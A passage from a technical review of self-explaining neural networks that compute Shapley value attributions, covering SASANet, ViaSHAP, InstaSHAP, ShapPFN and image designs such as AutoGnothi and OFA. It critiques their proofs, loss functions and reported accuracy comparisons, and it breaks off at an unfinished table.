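The trained networks probably still depended somewhat on feature order. When Sun and colleagues removed the second module, the predictions became slightly less accurate, which they attribute to the instability of order-dependent predictions. If the first module had been fully order-independent, averaging over orders would have changed nothing. This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would run the first module on the same features in several orders and measure how much its predictions vary, but the 2023 paper does not report one.

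In the second module, by contrast, an attribution that is too high by 0.2 raises the prediction by 0.2, unless errors in other attributions cancel it. Errors that cancel change only how the prediction is divided among features, but any remaining error makes the prediction worse, and there is no label loss on the final output to correct it.

Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible feature orders. The 39 features of the Income dataset can be read in about 2 × 10⁴⁶ orders and form about 550 billion subsets. One pass over the 199,523 training cases, with one order per case, supplies about 7.8 million partial inputs. Predictions for nearly all subsets therefore depend on how well the network generalises from those it was trained on.

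Sun and colleagues tested this by hiding random features of the test cases and having the first module predict from the rest. It did about as well as separate networks trained for each number of known features, judged by the area under the curve, which measures how reliably a model scores positive cases above negative ones. This is good evidence that the partial predictions contain information about the labels. But the measure depends only on how the cases are ranked. Doubling a network's log-odds for every subset of five features would leave its area under the curve at that size unchanged, yet it would change the marginal contributions calculated from those subsets. The result therefore doesn't establish that the partial predictions are accurate enough to produce accurate Shapley values.

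The assumption of unlimited capacity causes a problem on the Higgs data. Most of its features are continuous measurements, so two training cases rarely have exactly the same value. The average label among cases that match x is then just the label of x, which is 0 or 1. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a network that fully minimised the loss would have no finite Shapley values at these points. A test case may match no training case at all. SASANet can work on such data only because a real network smooths over similar cases, which the proof does not account for. The proof fits Income better, since most of its features are categorical and many people share the same values on a small subset of them.

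The proof also does not match the combined loss. SASANet's definition takes v(S) from the final output f(x_S), and the proof requires the second module to be trained on subsets as well as complete inputs. The combined loss trains that module only on complete inputs. One can fix this by taking v(S) from the first module, which Sun and colleagues use when they test predictions from partial inputs. If the first module is order-independent, the attributions are then the Shapley values of that game, and the two modules agree on the complete input. But the game then describes how the first module responds to missing features, although the second module makes the prediction.

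In their survey, Ji and colleagues, who include all three SASANet authors, list SASANet under all four Shapley axioms. But the design guarantees only that the attributions and φ₀ sum to the final prediction. A trained network satisfies symmetry, nullity and linearity to the extent that training succeeded.

### How large the attribution errors were

Sun and colleagues measured attribution error on three classification datasets. Besides Income, they used Higgs, where the task is to separate particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons from background events, and Fraud, a set of credit card transactions. For 1,000 test cases from each dataset, they estimated the reference Shapley values by averaging marginal contributions over 10,000 sampled orders. They repeated the test on shifted inputs, adding to each feature a large random amount on the same scale as the normalised data. The table shows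 root-mean-square errors. FastSHAP has no results on Higgs because its training took too long.

| Data | SASANet | KernelSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.332 |
| Higgs | 0.005 | 0.402 | – |
| Fraud | 0.033 | 0.514 | 0.473 |
| Income, shifted | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.522 |
| Higgs, shifted | 0.113 | 0.405 | – |
| Fraud, shifted | 0.082 | 0.494 | 0.550 |

SASANet's errors on unshifted inputs are small. In one Higgs case that Sun and colleagues examine, the largest attribution was 0.7, so an error of 0.005 would be less than 1 per cent of it. The reference values also contain sampling error. With 10,000 orders, their standard error is one hundredth of the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions. A standard deviation of 0.1 could produce an error of 0.001, so the Income error may partly reflect noise in the reference values. Explaining the Fraud error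 by sampling noise would require a standard deviation of 3.3, which makes it more likely that the second module was less accurate on that dataset.

The average on Fraud mostly reflects legitimate transactions, because only 112 of the 56,962 test transactions are frauds and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. An investigator would most want to read the explanations for the frauds, and their attributions must also add up to much more than those for legitimate transactions. The log-odds of fraud in the training data are about −6.4, so a prediction that starts from there needs attributions totalling at least 6.4 before fraud becomes the more likely outcome.

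It is also unclear which part of the proof this test checks. Sun and colleagues say SASANet can compute the outputs for many subsets efficiently by adding features one after another, but they do not say which module supplied those outputs. If the first module did, the reference values are averages of the second module's own training targets. The small errors would then show that distillation worked, but not that the first module's predictions are independent of the order of the features.

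On shifted inputs, the error rose more than twentyfold on Higgs and about two and a half times on Fraud. On Income, both this error and KernelSHAP's stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the shift hardly affected the network's outputs on that dataset. Sun and colleagues propose adding noise to the inputs during distillation, which would teach the second module to match the first on unusual inputs. This is easy because the second module's targets come from the first module and require no labels. However, the first module becomes order-independent only through training on labels, and the labels cover real data. On inputs far from those data, even accurate averages of its contributions may not be Shapley values.

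### The KernelSHAP comparison mixes two games

On unshifted inputs, KernelSHAP's errors in the table are about 16 to 350 times SASANet's. Sun and colleagues conclude that self-attribution is far more accurate, but the two methods use different value functions. The reference values come from SASANet's outputs on subsets, which approximate conditional expectations, whereas KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for the marginal game. Even if KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, its attributions would differ from the reference wherever the features depend on one another.

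In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, even exact marginal Shapley values would have a root-mean-square error of 0.25 against the conditional ones, due entirely to the choice of game.

Sun and colleagues' own analysis suggests that something similar happened on Higgs. In their example, KernelSHAP attributed −6.26 to one feature and +6.14 to another, while SASANet attributed no more than 0.7 to any feature. They say the two large values, which almost cancel, arise because KernelSHAP ignores the dependence between features. The marginal game can produce this pattern without any estimation error, as it did for the model 11x₁ − 10x₂, where two equal features received 5.5 and −5. A reader may well prefer SASANet's attributions here, but that is a preference for the conditional game and does not show that KernelSHAP estimated the marginal game badly.

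The comparison with FastSHAP is harder to interpret. If FastSHAP's surrogate was trained on masked inputs in the usual way, its value function should have been closer to SASANet's than KernelSHAP's was, yet its errors were nearly as large as KernelSHAP's. Sun and colleagues do not describe the value function they used for FastSHAP, so the errors could come from a value function different from SASANet's, insufficient training or both.

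The journal version, *Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation With Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2025), repeats the claim that self-attribution explains SASANet more accurately than post-hoc methods do. It also describes SASANet as, to its authors' knowledge, the first self-interpreting network with Shapley attributions for the model as a whole. The shallow network of Wang and colleagues already had such attributions in 2021, though for a much more limited class of functions, and HarsanyiNet had them in 2023.

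A fairer comparison would be easy to run because SASANet accepts any subset of features. KernelSHAP could use SASANet's own outputs for each subset instead of filling in the missing features. Both methods would then estimate the same Shapley values, and the test could show how many evaluations KernelSHAP needs to match SASANet's single pass.

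## Training the prediction and its attributions with one regression loss

Sun and colleagues gave SASANet two modules because they expected a prediction loss and an attribution loss to conflict in a single network. Alkhatib and colleagues use a single network in ViaSHAP. They define the prediction as the sum of the attributions, as SASANet had done two years earlier, and add one regression term to the ordinary prediction loss. The method can be used with almost any network trained by gradient descent, and on most of their datasets the attributions are close to the network's own Shapley values. But the regression term discourages the network from using interactions, an effect that Alkhatib and colleagues do not analyse.

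### The Shapley value as a weighted regression

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* groups estimation methods by the definition of the Shapley value they start from. SASANet's training targets come from the definition as an average over feature orders. KernelSHAP, FastSHAP and ViaSHAP start from a regression whose solution is the Shapley values.

The regression approximates a game by a simpler one in which each feature i adds a fixed amount φᵢ whenever it is present. The Shapley values are the amounts that minimise the weighted squared error

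Σ over S of ω(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ]²,

provided that they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one. The weights are called the Shapley kernel:

ω(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. Very small and very large coalitions weigh the most. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. For the empty and full coalitions the formula would divide by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the condition on the sum takes their place.

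With three features, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. In the running example, the Shapley values of 5.5, 3.5 and 2 give errors of −3.5, −3.5 and −2 for the single features and −4, −5.5 and −5.5 for the pairs. The average squared error is 17.5, and any other division of the 11 gives a larger average. An equal split, for instance, gives about 19.6.

An error of 17.5 is large for a game whose highest value is 11. The Shapley values are exact, but the error can't reach zero because no set of fixed amounts can reproduce a game with interactions.

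### From KernelSHAP to ViaSHAP

KernelSHAP solves this regression for one input at a time, while FastSHAP trains an explainer φ(x) to minimise the same error over many inputs. Jethani and colleagues point out that FastSHAP needs no Shapley values as training targets, because the regression compares sums of attributions with the model's outputs on coalitions. The model being explained stays fixed throughout.

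ViaSHAP has no separate model to explain. The network outputs the attributions φᵢ(x), and its prediction is f(x) = φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x). Let x^S be the input with the features outside S set to their baselines, and let f(0) be the output when every feature is at its baseline. The Shapley loss for the input x is

L_φ(x) = the average over S of [f(x^S) − f(0) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ(x)]²,

with coalitions drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel. The same network supplies both sides of the comparison. For f(x^S), it processes the masked input and adds up all the resulting attributions. For the other side, it processes the complete input and adds up only the attributions of the features in S.

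One pass of the training algorithm treats each case x with label y as follows.

1. Draw a coalition S.
2. Run the network on x, add up the attributions and compute the prediction loss against y.
3. Run the network on the masked input and on the all-baseline input, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Square the gap between this difference and the sum of the attributions for the features in S.
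5. Add β times the squared gap to the prediction loss, then update the network along the gradient of the total.

The constant β sets how much the attributions count relative to the prediction. A classifier has a separate set of attributions for each class. The loss formula sums the squared gaps over all classes, but the printed algorithm computes the gap only for the labeled class.

Shapley values sum to f(x) − f(0), so the attributions can match them only if the network outputs zero at the baseline. The shallow network of Wang and colleagues always does. For tasks where this is unsuitable, such as regression, Alkhatib and colleagues propose a relaxed version that adds a learned constant to the prediction. On 25 classification datasets, the relaxed version made no significant difference to the predictions or the attributions.

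### What the theorem covers

In their main theorem, Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimises the Shapley loss computes the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. The proof assumes that the minimum loss is zero. The theorem is correct because a network can reach zero loss, for example by outputting only zeros, but zero loss is a very strong condition.

If the Shapley loss is zero on every input, then f(x^S) − f(0) equals the sum of the attributions of the features in S for every coalition S. When S contains only feature i, this makes φᵢ(x) the difference between the output with feature i alone and the output at the baseline, which depends only on xᵢ. The network is therefore a generalized additive model, for which exact Shapley values are easy to obtain anyway.

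If the game is fixed and has interactions, the minimum is above zero, so this proof does not apply. The conclusion still follows from the regression described above. That is enough for FastSHAP, where training changes only the explainer. In ViaSHAP, each update can also change the masked outputs and the prediction, so the game changes along with the attributions.

The theorem also doesn't cover the combined loss that ViaSHAP trains with, but a different argument covers much of this case. Suppose the network is flexible enough to shift credit between features at x without changing the total. The credits at x affect the prediction loss there only through their total, and the same is true of the Shapley loss at any other input that becomes x when masked. Shifting credit therefore changes only the Shapley loss at x, so the best way to divide f(x) among the features is the solution of the regression.

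For any positive β, a sufficiently flexible network that minimises the combined loss would thus report the exact Shapley values of the function it has learned, if f(0) is zero. If f(0) is not zero, each attribution would be too high by f(0)/n. In this idealised case, β affects which function the network learns but not whether the division is correct.

Alkhatib and colleagues also derive error bounds for training that stops with the loss above zero, and these bounds shrink as the loss does. The bounds are not very informative for a network with interactions. In the running example, the loss is 17.5 even when the attributions have no error.

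### The loss as a penalty on interactions

Two features are enough to show how the Shapley loss changes the function. Assume f(0) = 0, and let v₁ and v₂ be the outputs when only the first or only the second feature is present. The interaction is I = f(x) − v₁ − v₂, and the Shapley values are v₁ + I/2 and v₂ + I/2. The network draws each of the two single-feature coalitions half the time, and the error for each is −I/2. The loss at the exact Shapley values is therefore

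½ × (I/2)² + ½ × (I/2)² = I²/4.

No other division of f(x) gives a smaller loss. Once the attributions are right, training can reduce the Shapley loss further only by making the interaction smaller.

Suppose the label is 1 when two binary features are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and that all four inputs are equally common. A network trained on the labels alone can fit them perfectly, with I = 1 at the input (1, 1). Now suppose we add the Shapley loss with β = 10, use squared error for the prediction loss, and fix the output at (0, 0) to zero. We can then calculate the best outputs by hand for a network with unlimited capacity.

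| Training | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| β = 10, masked outputs can change | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| β = 10, masked outputs held fixed in each update | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

The second row is for the algorithm as Alkhatib and colleagues print it, which takes the gradient of the whole loss. Training then lowers the prediction at (1, 1) and raises the outputs for the single features until most of the interaction is gone. The attributions at (1, 1) are about 0.35 each, the correct Shapley values for a function that fits the labels poorly.

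An implementation could instead block the gradient through the masked outputs, treating them as fixed targets in each update. The loss would still change the function, because the attributions in the loss also determine the prediction. At the exact Shapley values, each attribution exceeds its target by I/2, so an update lowers both attributions and their sum. In this example the fit becomes worse, because only the prediction at (1, 1) can change. To train only how the sum is divided between the attributions, a designer would have to block the gradient through the masked outputs and also prevent the Shapley loss from changing the sum.

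Satisfying the penalty need not raise the prediction loss when the masked inputs never occur as real data. For example, with the two features that are always equal and x₁ as the label, the network has training labels only for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it can output 0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and still bring both losses to zero. Outputs of 1 and 0 at those two inputs would also give zero loss, so the combined loss does not determine how much credit each correlated feature gets.

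Weak interactions can also make an explanation easier to use. In a nearly additive game, a feature contributes about the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is close to each of those contributions as well as being their average. Weak interactions are a drawback when the true relationship contains interactions that can be learned from the data, as in the example with four inputs.

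### How closely the attributions match

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 public classification datasets with between 5 and 220 features. They set β to 10 and drew 32 coalitions per case. Their main version of ViaSHAP is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which represents a function of many variables by adding and chaining learned functions of one variable. To get reference values, they ran an unbiased version of KernelSHAP on each trained network until it converged.

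They compared the two sets of values in three ways. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of attributions are proportional. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the features are in the same order in both lists. R² compares the amounts, and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the errors are as large as they would be if every feature were given the mean attribution. The table shows each measure's median across the 25 dataset averages.

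| Attributions | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViaSHAP, default | 0.886 | 0.746 | – |
| ViaSHAP without a link function | 0.981 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| FastSHAP, explaining the network in the row above | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.890 |

The default version uses a link function to convert the sum of the attributions into a probability. This can put the attributions on a different scale from the reference values, so Alkhatib and colleagues do not report R² for this version. Removing the link function improved the match with the reference values on nearly every dataset. On MC1, for example, the cosine similarity rose from 0.466 to 0.951.

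Predictions got worse on some datasets, with the area under the curve falling from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2 and from 0.996 to 0.944 on Satellite, although it rose slightly on several others. The default version of ViaSHAP achieved the best average rank among the seven predictors in the study, but a different version produced the most accurate attributions.

Results were poor on some datasets, which the medians don't show. Without the link function, R² was above 0.99 on six datasets but only 0.333 on Indian Pines, which has 220 features, and 0.429 on a 51-feature dataset about automated theorem proving. The four datasets with the lowest R² all had at least 27 features and at least four classes. Cosine similarity can also be high even when the less important features are ranked in the wrong order. On Bank32nh, which has 32 features, the cosine similarity was 0.948 but the rank correlation was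 0.648.

The two multilayer perceptrons did not differ significantly from the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in cosine similarity, but the smaller one was significantly worse in rank correlation. The accuracy of the attributions therefore depends partly on the architecture, which is expected because the method guarantees only their sum.

FastSHAP was more accurate than ViaSHAP on four of the 25 datasets, where it led on all three measures. The difference was largest where FastSHAP did badly, as on Satellite, where its R² was 0.126 and ViaSHAP's was 0.873. Unlike in the comparison between SASANet and KernelSHAP, the reference values here treat missing features the same way ViaSHAP did in training. But Alkhatib and colleagues say only that they ran FastSHAP with its default settings. If those included a surrogate, FastSHAP learned from a different network's responses to masked inputs, which could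 explain part of its error.

ViaSHAP also has the advantage that its loss can make the function itself easier to explain, while FastSHAP has to take the function as it is. The comparison therefore shows that ViaSHAP explains its own predictions more accurately than FastSHAP does, but not that it would be better at explaining an ordinary network.

### The effect of β and the number of coalitions

As Alkhatib and colleagues raised β, the attributions moved closer to the reference values and the area under the curve hardly changed. They conclude that a designer can improve the attributions without sacrificing predictive performance. Above a β of about 200, however, the networks no longer learned properly.

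The two-feature case suggests two explanations for this improvement. A larger β can make the network divide its output among the features more accurately, or it can remove interactions between features, which leaves less to divide. Both effects bring the attributions closer to the network's Shapley values, so similarity to KernelSHAP cannot distinguish them. Measuring the interactions in networks trained with different values of β would show how much each effect contributes, but the paper does not do this.

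On five of the six datasets for which Alkhatib and colleagues plot loss curves, the Shapley loss multiplied by β soon fell below the prediction loss. Since interactions set a minimum for the Shapley loss, this is some indirect evidence that the remaining interactions were weak on these datasets. A firmer conclusion would require comparing the Shapley loss with how much the outputs vary between coalitions. On the theorem-proving data, the Shapley loss stayed high throughout training, and the attributions were among the least accurate.

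The number of coalitions per case had much less influence than β. Alkhatib and colleagues varied it from 1 to 128 and found that even one was enough to train the network effectively. Each case gets new coalitions every time it comes up in training, so the network still learns from many of them.

Forcing the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅) made no significant difference either. ViaSHAP's attributions already sum to f(x), so they can miss this target only by f(0), which the Shapley loss already pushes towards zero.

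### The connection with additive models

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, describe KernelSHAP as fitting an additive model around one input, and FastSHAP as fitting one across all inputs. In their view, this link with additive models explains why Shapley values are slow to compute and limited in what they can express.

Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the models have no interactions. For example, at (1, 1, 1), the function 5.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ + 2x₃ has the same Shapley values as the running example, even though it is purely additive and the running example has two- and three-feature interactions.

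As a practical check, Enouen and Liu therefore propose training a generalized additive model on the same data. If it predicts as well as the unrestricted model, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does much worse, the Shapley values probably obscure important interactions. Enouen and Liu report that additive models, sometimes with pairwise terms, often match the best results on tabular data, but they found a large gap between the additive and unrestricted models in classifying photographs of birds.

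This check is less reliable for the conditional game that Enouen and Liu use. In the example of two features that are always equal, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ is additive. But at (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the value of the conditional game by 0.5, and knowing both raises it by the same total amount. The separate gains sum to 1, so the game contains an interaction of −0.5. This interaction comes from redundancy in the data, not from the model. Enouen and Liu prove that when features are correlated, some additive models have interactions in the conditional game. An additive model can therefore pass the accuracy check on data where Shapley values still mix the effects of correlated features.

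InstaSHAP uses this connection to train a generalized additive model. Its loss masks the model's outputs so that the fitted functions give the Shapley values in one forward pass. InstaSHAP builds the additive structure into the model, whereas ViaSHAP allows each attribution to depend on every feature. However, ViaSHAP's loss favours functions that do not require this flexibility, and increasing β moves ViaSHAP towards a generalized additive model.

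This may explain why a large β did so little harm on Alkhatib and colleagues' tabular data. If additive functions predict those datasets well, a penalty on interactions removes little that is needed for prediction. Some of the penalty may also fall on masked inputs that never occur, where it cannot affect test accuracy. Neither reason would apply to a task that depends on interactions between real inputs, so a large β could do more harm there.

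### Extending the loss to a tabular foundation model

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, add ViaSHAP's loss to a network that can predict on a new dataset without further training. Such a network trains in advance on many synthetic datasets. It then takes a table of labelled cases along with the new cases, and infers from the table how the features relate to the labels. Their version, ShapPFN, outputs a base value shared by all new cases plus one attribution per feature.

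ShapPFN uses marginal expectations instead of baseline replacement. For each sampled coalition of features, the loss penalises the gap between the average output and the sum of the base value and the attributions of the features present.

The same value function had failed in ViaSHAP. When Alkhatib and colleagues trained their network with marginal expectations, R² was negative on 11 of 14 datasets, and the area under the curve fell on 13 of them. ShapPFN's results show that the marginal game and the regression loss can be combined without this failure. The base value may be part of the reason for the difference, though neither paper tests this. Marginal Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the average output, and ViaSHAP without an added constant can satisfy this only if its average output is zero.

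On 14 datasets with few features, ShapPFN's attributions had an average R² of 0.963 and a rank correlation of 0.954 with KernelSHAP's values. Sena and Azevedo trained the same architecture without the Shapley loss. It still computed each prediction as a sum of attributions, but the average R² fell to 0.179, with negative values on three datasets. This is direct evidence that the additive form alone does not make the attributions match KernelSHAP's values.

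Raising the weight on the Shapley loss did more harm than in ViaSHAP. On the datasets used for tuning, increasing it from 1 to 10 lowered the area under the curve from 0.829 to 0.798 and left the cosine similarity at 0.979. At a weight of 50, the area fell to 0.777 and the cosine similarity to 0.890. The two papers scale their losses differently, so these weights do not correspond to particular values of β. A penalty on interactions would reduce accuracy in this way, but a large second loss could also make the network harder to train, which would better explain the drop in cosine similarity.

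## Adding Shapley outputs to image networks

A vision transformer, an image network built on attention, often divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches. Even if each patch counts as a single feature, the picture has nearly as many features as the largest table in ViaSHAP's main tests, which had 220, and the patches form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions. Three designs start from a pretrained network and train it, or a part attached to it, to output a Shapley value for each patch and class.

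*Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026) computes the prediction from the attributions, as ViaSHAP does. OFA, the method in *One For All* (Naouar, Vogt and colleagues, 2025), does the same. AutoGnothi, the system in *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), instead leaves an existing classifier unchanged and attaches a small network that outputs attributions alongside the prediction.

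### Running a network on part of an image

Attention accepts any number of inputs, so a transformer can process an incomplete image without filling in the missing patches. AutoGnothi keeps all the patches but blocks attention to those treated as missing, so they cannot affect the rest of the network. Fan and colleagues drop the missing patches, which has the same effect on the visible ones as long as each visible patch keeps its position code.

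Fan and colleagues also adapt ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid. They set absent patches to zero and use only the outputs at visible positions, but the sharp edges of the zeroed patches can influence the outputs of neighbouring patches. OFA replaces every absent patch with the same learned vector, so the network can detect where patches are missing. The network also outputs numbers for those positions.

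All three designs include masked images in training, so the networks learn how to respond to missing patches.

### AutoGnothi puts the attributions beside the prediction

AutoGnothi adds a side branch to a transformer classifier whose weights stay frozen. A learned layer reduces the size of the features from each classifier block before they enter the matching block of the branch. With a reduction factor of 8, for example, 768 numbers per patch become 96. Training has two stages, both of which update only the branch.

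1. The branch learns to be a surrogate, which predicts the classifier's output for the complete image from a masked version. For each image, the program first draws the number of patches to hide and then draws the patches. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the surrogate's class probabilities are from the classifier's.
2. A copy of the branch, with a new final part, becomes the explainer. It receives the complete image and learns attributions from the FastSHAP loss, with the surrogate's outputs as the value function. Each image gets 16 masks, and the program pairs each mask with its complement to reduce noise.

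An ideal surrogate would output the classifier's average probabilities over all images that share the visible patches, so the game is close to the classifier's conditional game. On a complete image, the ideal surrogate would match the classifier exactly.

A correction then adds an equal amount to every attribution, so that they sum to the surrogate's output for the complete image minus its output for an empty one. Jethani and colleagues, who used the same correction in FastSHAP, prove that it always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values. But the correction needs the surrogate's outputs, and *Gnothi Seauton* reports parameter counts for the finished system that include only the classifier and the explainer. The reported single pass therefore either skips the correction or leaves out some of the computation it requires.

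Even with the correction, the attributions do not sum to the prediction the user sees. Suppose the classifier gives a 0.9 probability that a picture shows a dog, while the surrogate gives 0.6 for the complete picture and 0.1 for an empty one. Perfect attributions for the surrogate would sum to 0.5, and the user could not tell from them that the classifier was more confident. Replacing the classifier's final layer would change the predictions but not the attributions, because the side branch takes its input only from the earlier layers.

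The reported accuracies suggest that the surrogate and the classifier sometimes disagree. On Yelp reviews, the classifier, a language model, labelled 90.1 per cent of complete reviews correctly, while the surrogate labelled 92.8 per cent of masked reviews correctly. If both figures come from the same reviews, the two networks chose different labels for at least 2.7 per cent of them.

*Gnothi Seauton* describes AutoGnothi as theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability, but the method is closer to a learned post-hoc explainer that shares the classifier's features and forward pass. Fan and colleagues object that such methods explain the surrogate instead of the model in question, and the objection applies here. The design does suit someone who must explain a classifier already in use, because the classifier's predictions stay exactly the same. *Gnothi Seauton* justifies freezing the classifier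 by arguing that retraining it would leave doubt about whether the explanation still concerned the same model.

They also tested two alternatives on a base-size vision transformer. Training only an explanation head on the frozen features gave worse explanation scores. Training the classifier and the explanation head together did too, and it also reduced accuracy. The gradients for the two tasks often conflicted, as Sun and colleagues had expected when they gave SASANet two modules. Joint training does not make one output depend on the other, because the prediction and the attributions still come from separate heads.

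### What the guarantees for AutoGnothi cover

*Gnothi Seauton* gives one theorem for each training stage. The first, as printed, implies that the gap between the surrogate and the classifier falls to zero with enough training. This cannot hold in general, because a masked image contains less information than the complete one. The proof shows that the loss approaches its lowest possible value, but the final bound leaves that value out. The proof also assumes that the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the network's weights, with a single minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks.

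The second theorem limits the explainer's attribution error. If the loss exceeds its minimum by ε, the average distance between the attributions and the Shapley values is at most √(2Hε), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). For n = 196 patches, 2H is about 11.7, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 requires an excess loss below 0.00001. The minimum loss is unknown, because interactions keep it above zero.

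The bound comes from ViT Shapley, the separate explainer on which AutoGnothi builds. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, say that the bound is unappealing as an evaluation measure because it is loose and the minimum loss is unknown, though they consider the validation loss a sound basis for choosing between explainers. In AutoGnothi, the bound also applies only to the surrogate's Shapley values and does not limit the difference between the surrogate and the classifier.

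### Adding up patch attributions

Fan and colleagues remove the transformer's class token, an extra input that normally gathers information for the prediction. A shared output layer instead turns each patch's final features into one attribution per class. The sum over patches is the class score. For ResNet-50, they alter one stride (the step between the positions where a filter applies) to get a 14 × 14 grid of outputs. They start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tune the network with the total loss

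cross-entropy + λ × [Σ over i in S of φᵢ(x_S) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ(x)]².

The first sum comes from running the network on the visible patches S alone, and the second adds the attributions those patches get when the network runs on the complete image. This is the Shapley loss that Alkhatib and colleagues use in ViaSHAP, with one simplification. ViaSHAP needs training to push its output at the baseline towards zero, but here the architecture ensures that the class scores are zero when no patch is visible, because there are no attributions to add.

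Summing the attributions does not by itself ensure that each one describes its own patch. Attention mixes information across the image, so the output at one position can contain evidence from anywhere. A network trained only to classify could attribute all the evidence for a dog to a corner patch. The Shapley loss would penalize this, because the corner patch could not provide the same evidence when it was the only visible patch.

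*SAP-ViT* (2026), a newer design for medical images, uses a linear output layer, so each class score splits exactly into one term per patch. But these terms belong to last-layer features, after attention has mixed the patches, so they don't exactly measure the contribution of each image region. The paper describes mapping them back to the input as approximate.

As in ViaSHAP, the Shapley loss discourages interactions, so its weight λ also affects how the network classifies. The network may need interactions between patches to recognise shapes that span several of them.

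The loss also draws a class uniformly at random each time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the predicted class gets only a thousandth of the draws, although it is the class whose explanation a user is most likely to want. Its larger scores may produce larger errors, which would partly make up for the infrequent draws.

### OFA trains two numbers per patch

OFA adapts Segmenter, a network for dividing an image into labelled regions, to predict one class for the whole image. It combines a pretrained vision transformer with a single further transformer block, and Naouar and colleagues train the whole network. For each patch and class, OFA outputs two numbers, φ⁺ and φ⁻. These correspond to the two halves of the Shapley formula: the average value of coalitions that include the patch, and the average value of the same coalitions without it. The attribution is φ⁺ − φ⁻, and the prediction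 is

σ(Σ over all patches of [φ⁺ − φ⁻]),

where σ turns scores into probabilities. The prediction therefore comes directly from the attributions.

The training objective adds three losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary classification loss on this prediction. For the second, the network receives a masked image and must still predict the label, using the score

Σ over visible patches of φ⁺ + Σ over absent patches of φ⁻.

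The third loss compares this score's probabilities with those the same formula gives when φ⁺ and φ⁻ come from the complete image. For this comparison, Naouar and colleagues draw 32 masks per image and again use the KL divergence. The second loss uses labels, so the outputs for partial images must be useful predictions, as in SASANet. Neither ViaSHAP nor the network by Fan and colleagues has this requirement.

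The two formulas give different results for a complete image. When every patch is visible, the masked-image score is the sum of φ⁺ alone. In a two-class task where φ⁺ sums to 2 and φ⁻ sums to 1, OFA predicts a probability of 0.73, but the masked-image formula gives 0.88. If the third loss were zero for every mask, φ⁻ would sum to the score of an empty image. The prediction would then be the complete image's score minus the empty image's score, and the attributions would be the correct Shapley values for the scores.

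The subtraction matters when some classes are rare. If a disease appears in 10 per cent of the images, the best log-odds score for an empty image is about −2.2. The first two losses then favour complete-image scores that differ by 2.2. This gives the network two inconsistent targets, although the attributions are still linked to the prediction.

The trained φ⁺ and φ⁻ also differ from the halves of the Shapley value they correspond to. If every coalition had a value of 1, each patch's φ⁺ would be 1 by definition, and the sum over 196 patches would be 196, not 1. The trained φ⁺ and φ⁻ are therefore convenient components of a score, and only their difference can be read as a Shapley value.

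Naouar and colleagues prefer the KL divergence because it treats the outputs as probabilities. However, it penalizes errors in confident predictions much less. If the two scores are 0 and 2 in log-odds, the loss is 0.43. If they are 6 and 8, it is only 0.003, because both probabilities are close to 1. The attributions can therefore be wrong by a total of 2 with almost no penalty when the classifier is most certain.

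### What follows from computing the prediction this way

In Fan and colleagues' network and in OFA, the attributions always describe the prediction the user receives. If their sum is too high, the prediction is wrong too, and the classification loss penalises the error. In AutoGnothi, the attributions can be wrong while the classifier is right, so measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem. To detect a mismatch in the total, a user would have to compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's for each image.

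No design guarantees that the total is divided correctly among patches. AutoGnothi, with an accurate surrogate and a well-trained explainer, could produce better Shapley values than a network that sums poorly trained attributions. Making the prediction by summing attributions removes one source of error, the gap between the explained model and the predicting model, but it requires changing the predictor.

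### Explanation scores on images

*Gnothi Seauton* runs the removal test in both directions and reports the area under the curve of predicted probabilities. Insertion adds patches from the highest-ranked down, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes them in the same order, so a lower score is better. On 1,000 images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AutoGnothi scored 0.987 on insertion and 0.795 on deletion with a base-size vision transformer. ViT Shapley scored 0.984 and 0.812. A random ranking scored 0.958 on both tests, which leaves little room for insertion to distinguish good explanations.

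The paper's tables do not support its claim that AutoGnothi consistently achieved the best scores across datasets. They compare AutoGnothi with ViT Shapley in eight settings, counting the two classes of an X-ray dataset separately. AutoGnothi did better on deletion in seven settings but worse on insertion in six. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs, RISE, which tests random masks, had the best insertion score, at 0.958 against AutoGnothi's 0.938.

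The experiment with different sizes of side branch suggests a reason for this pattern.

| Width of side branch, relative to the classifier | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
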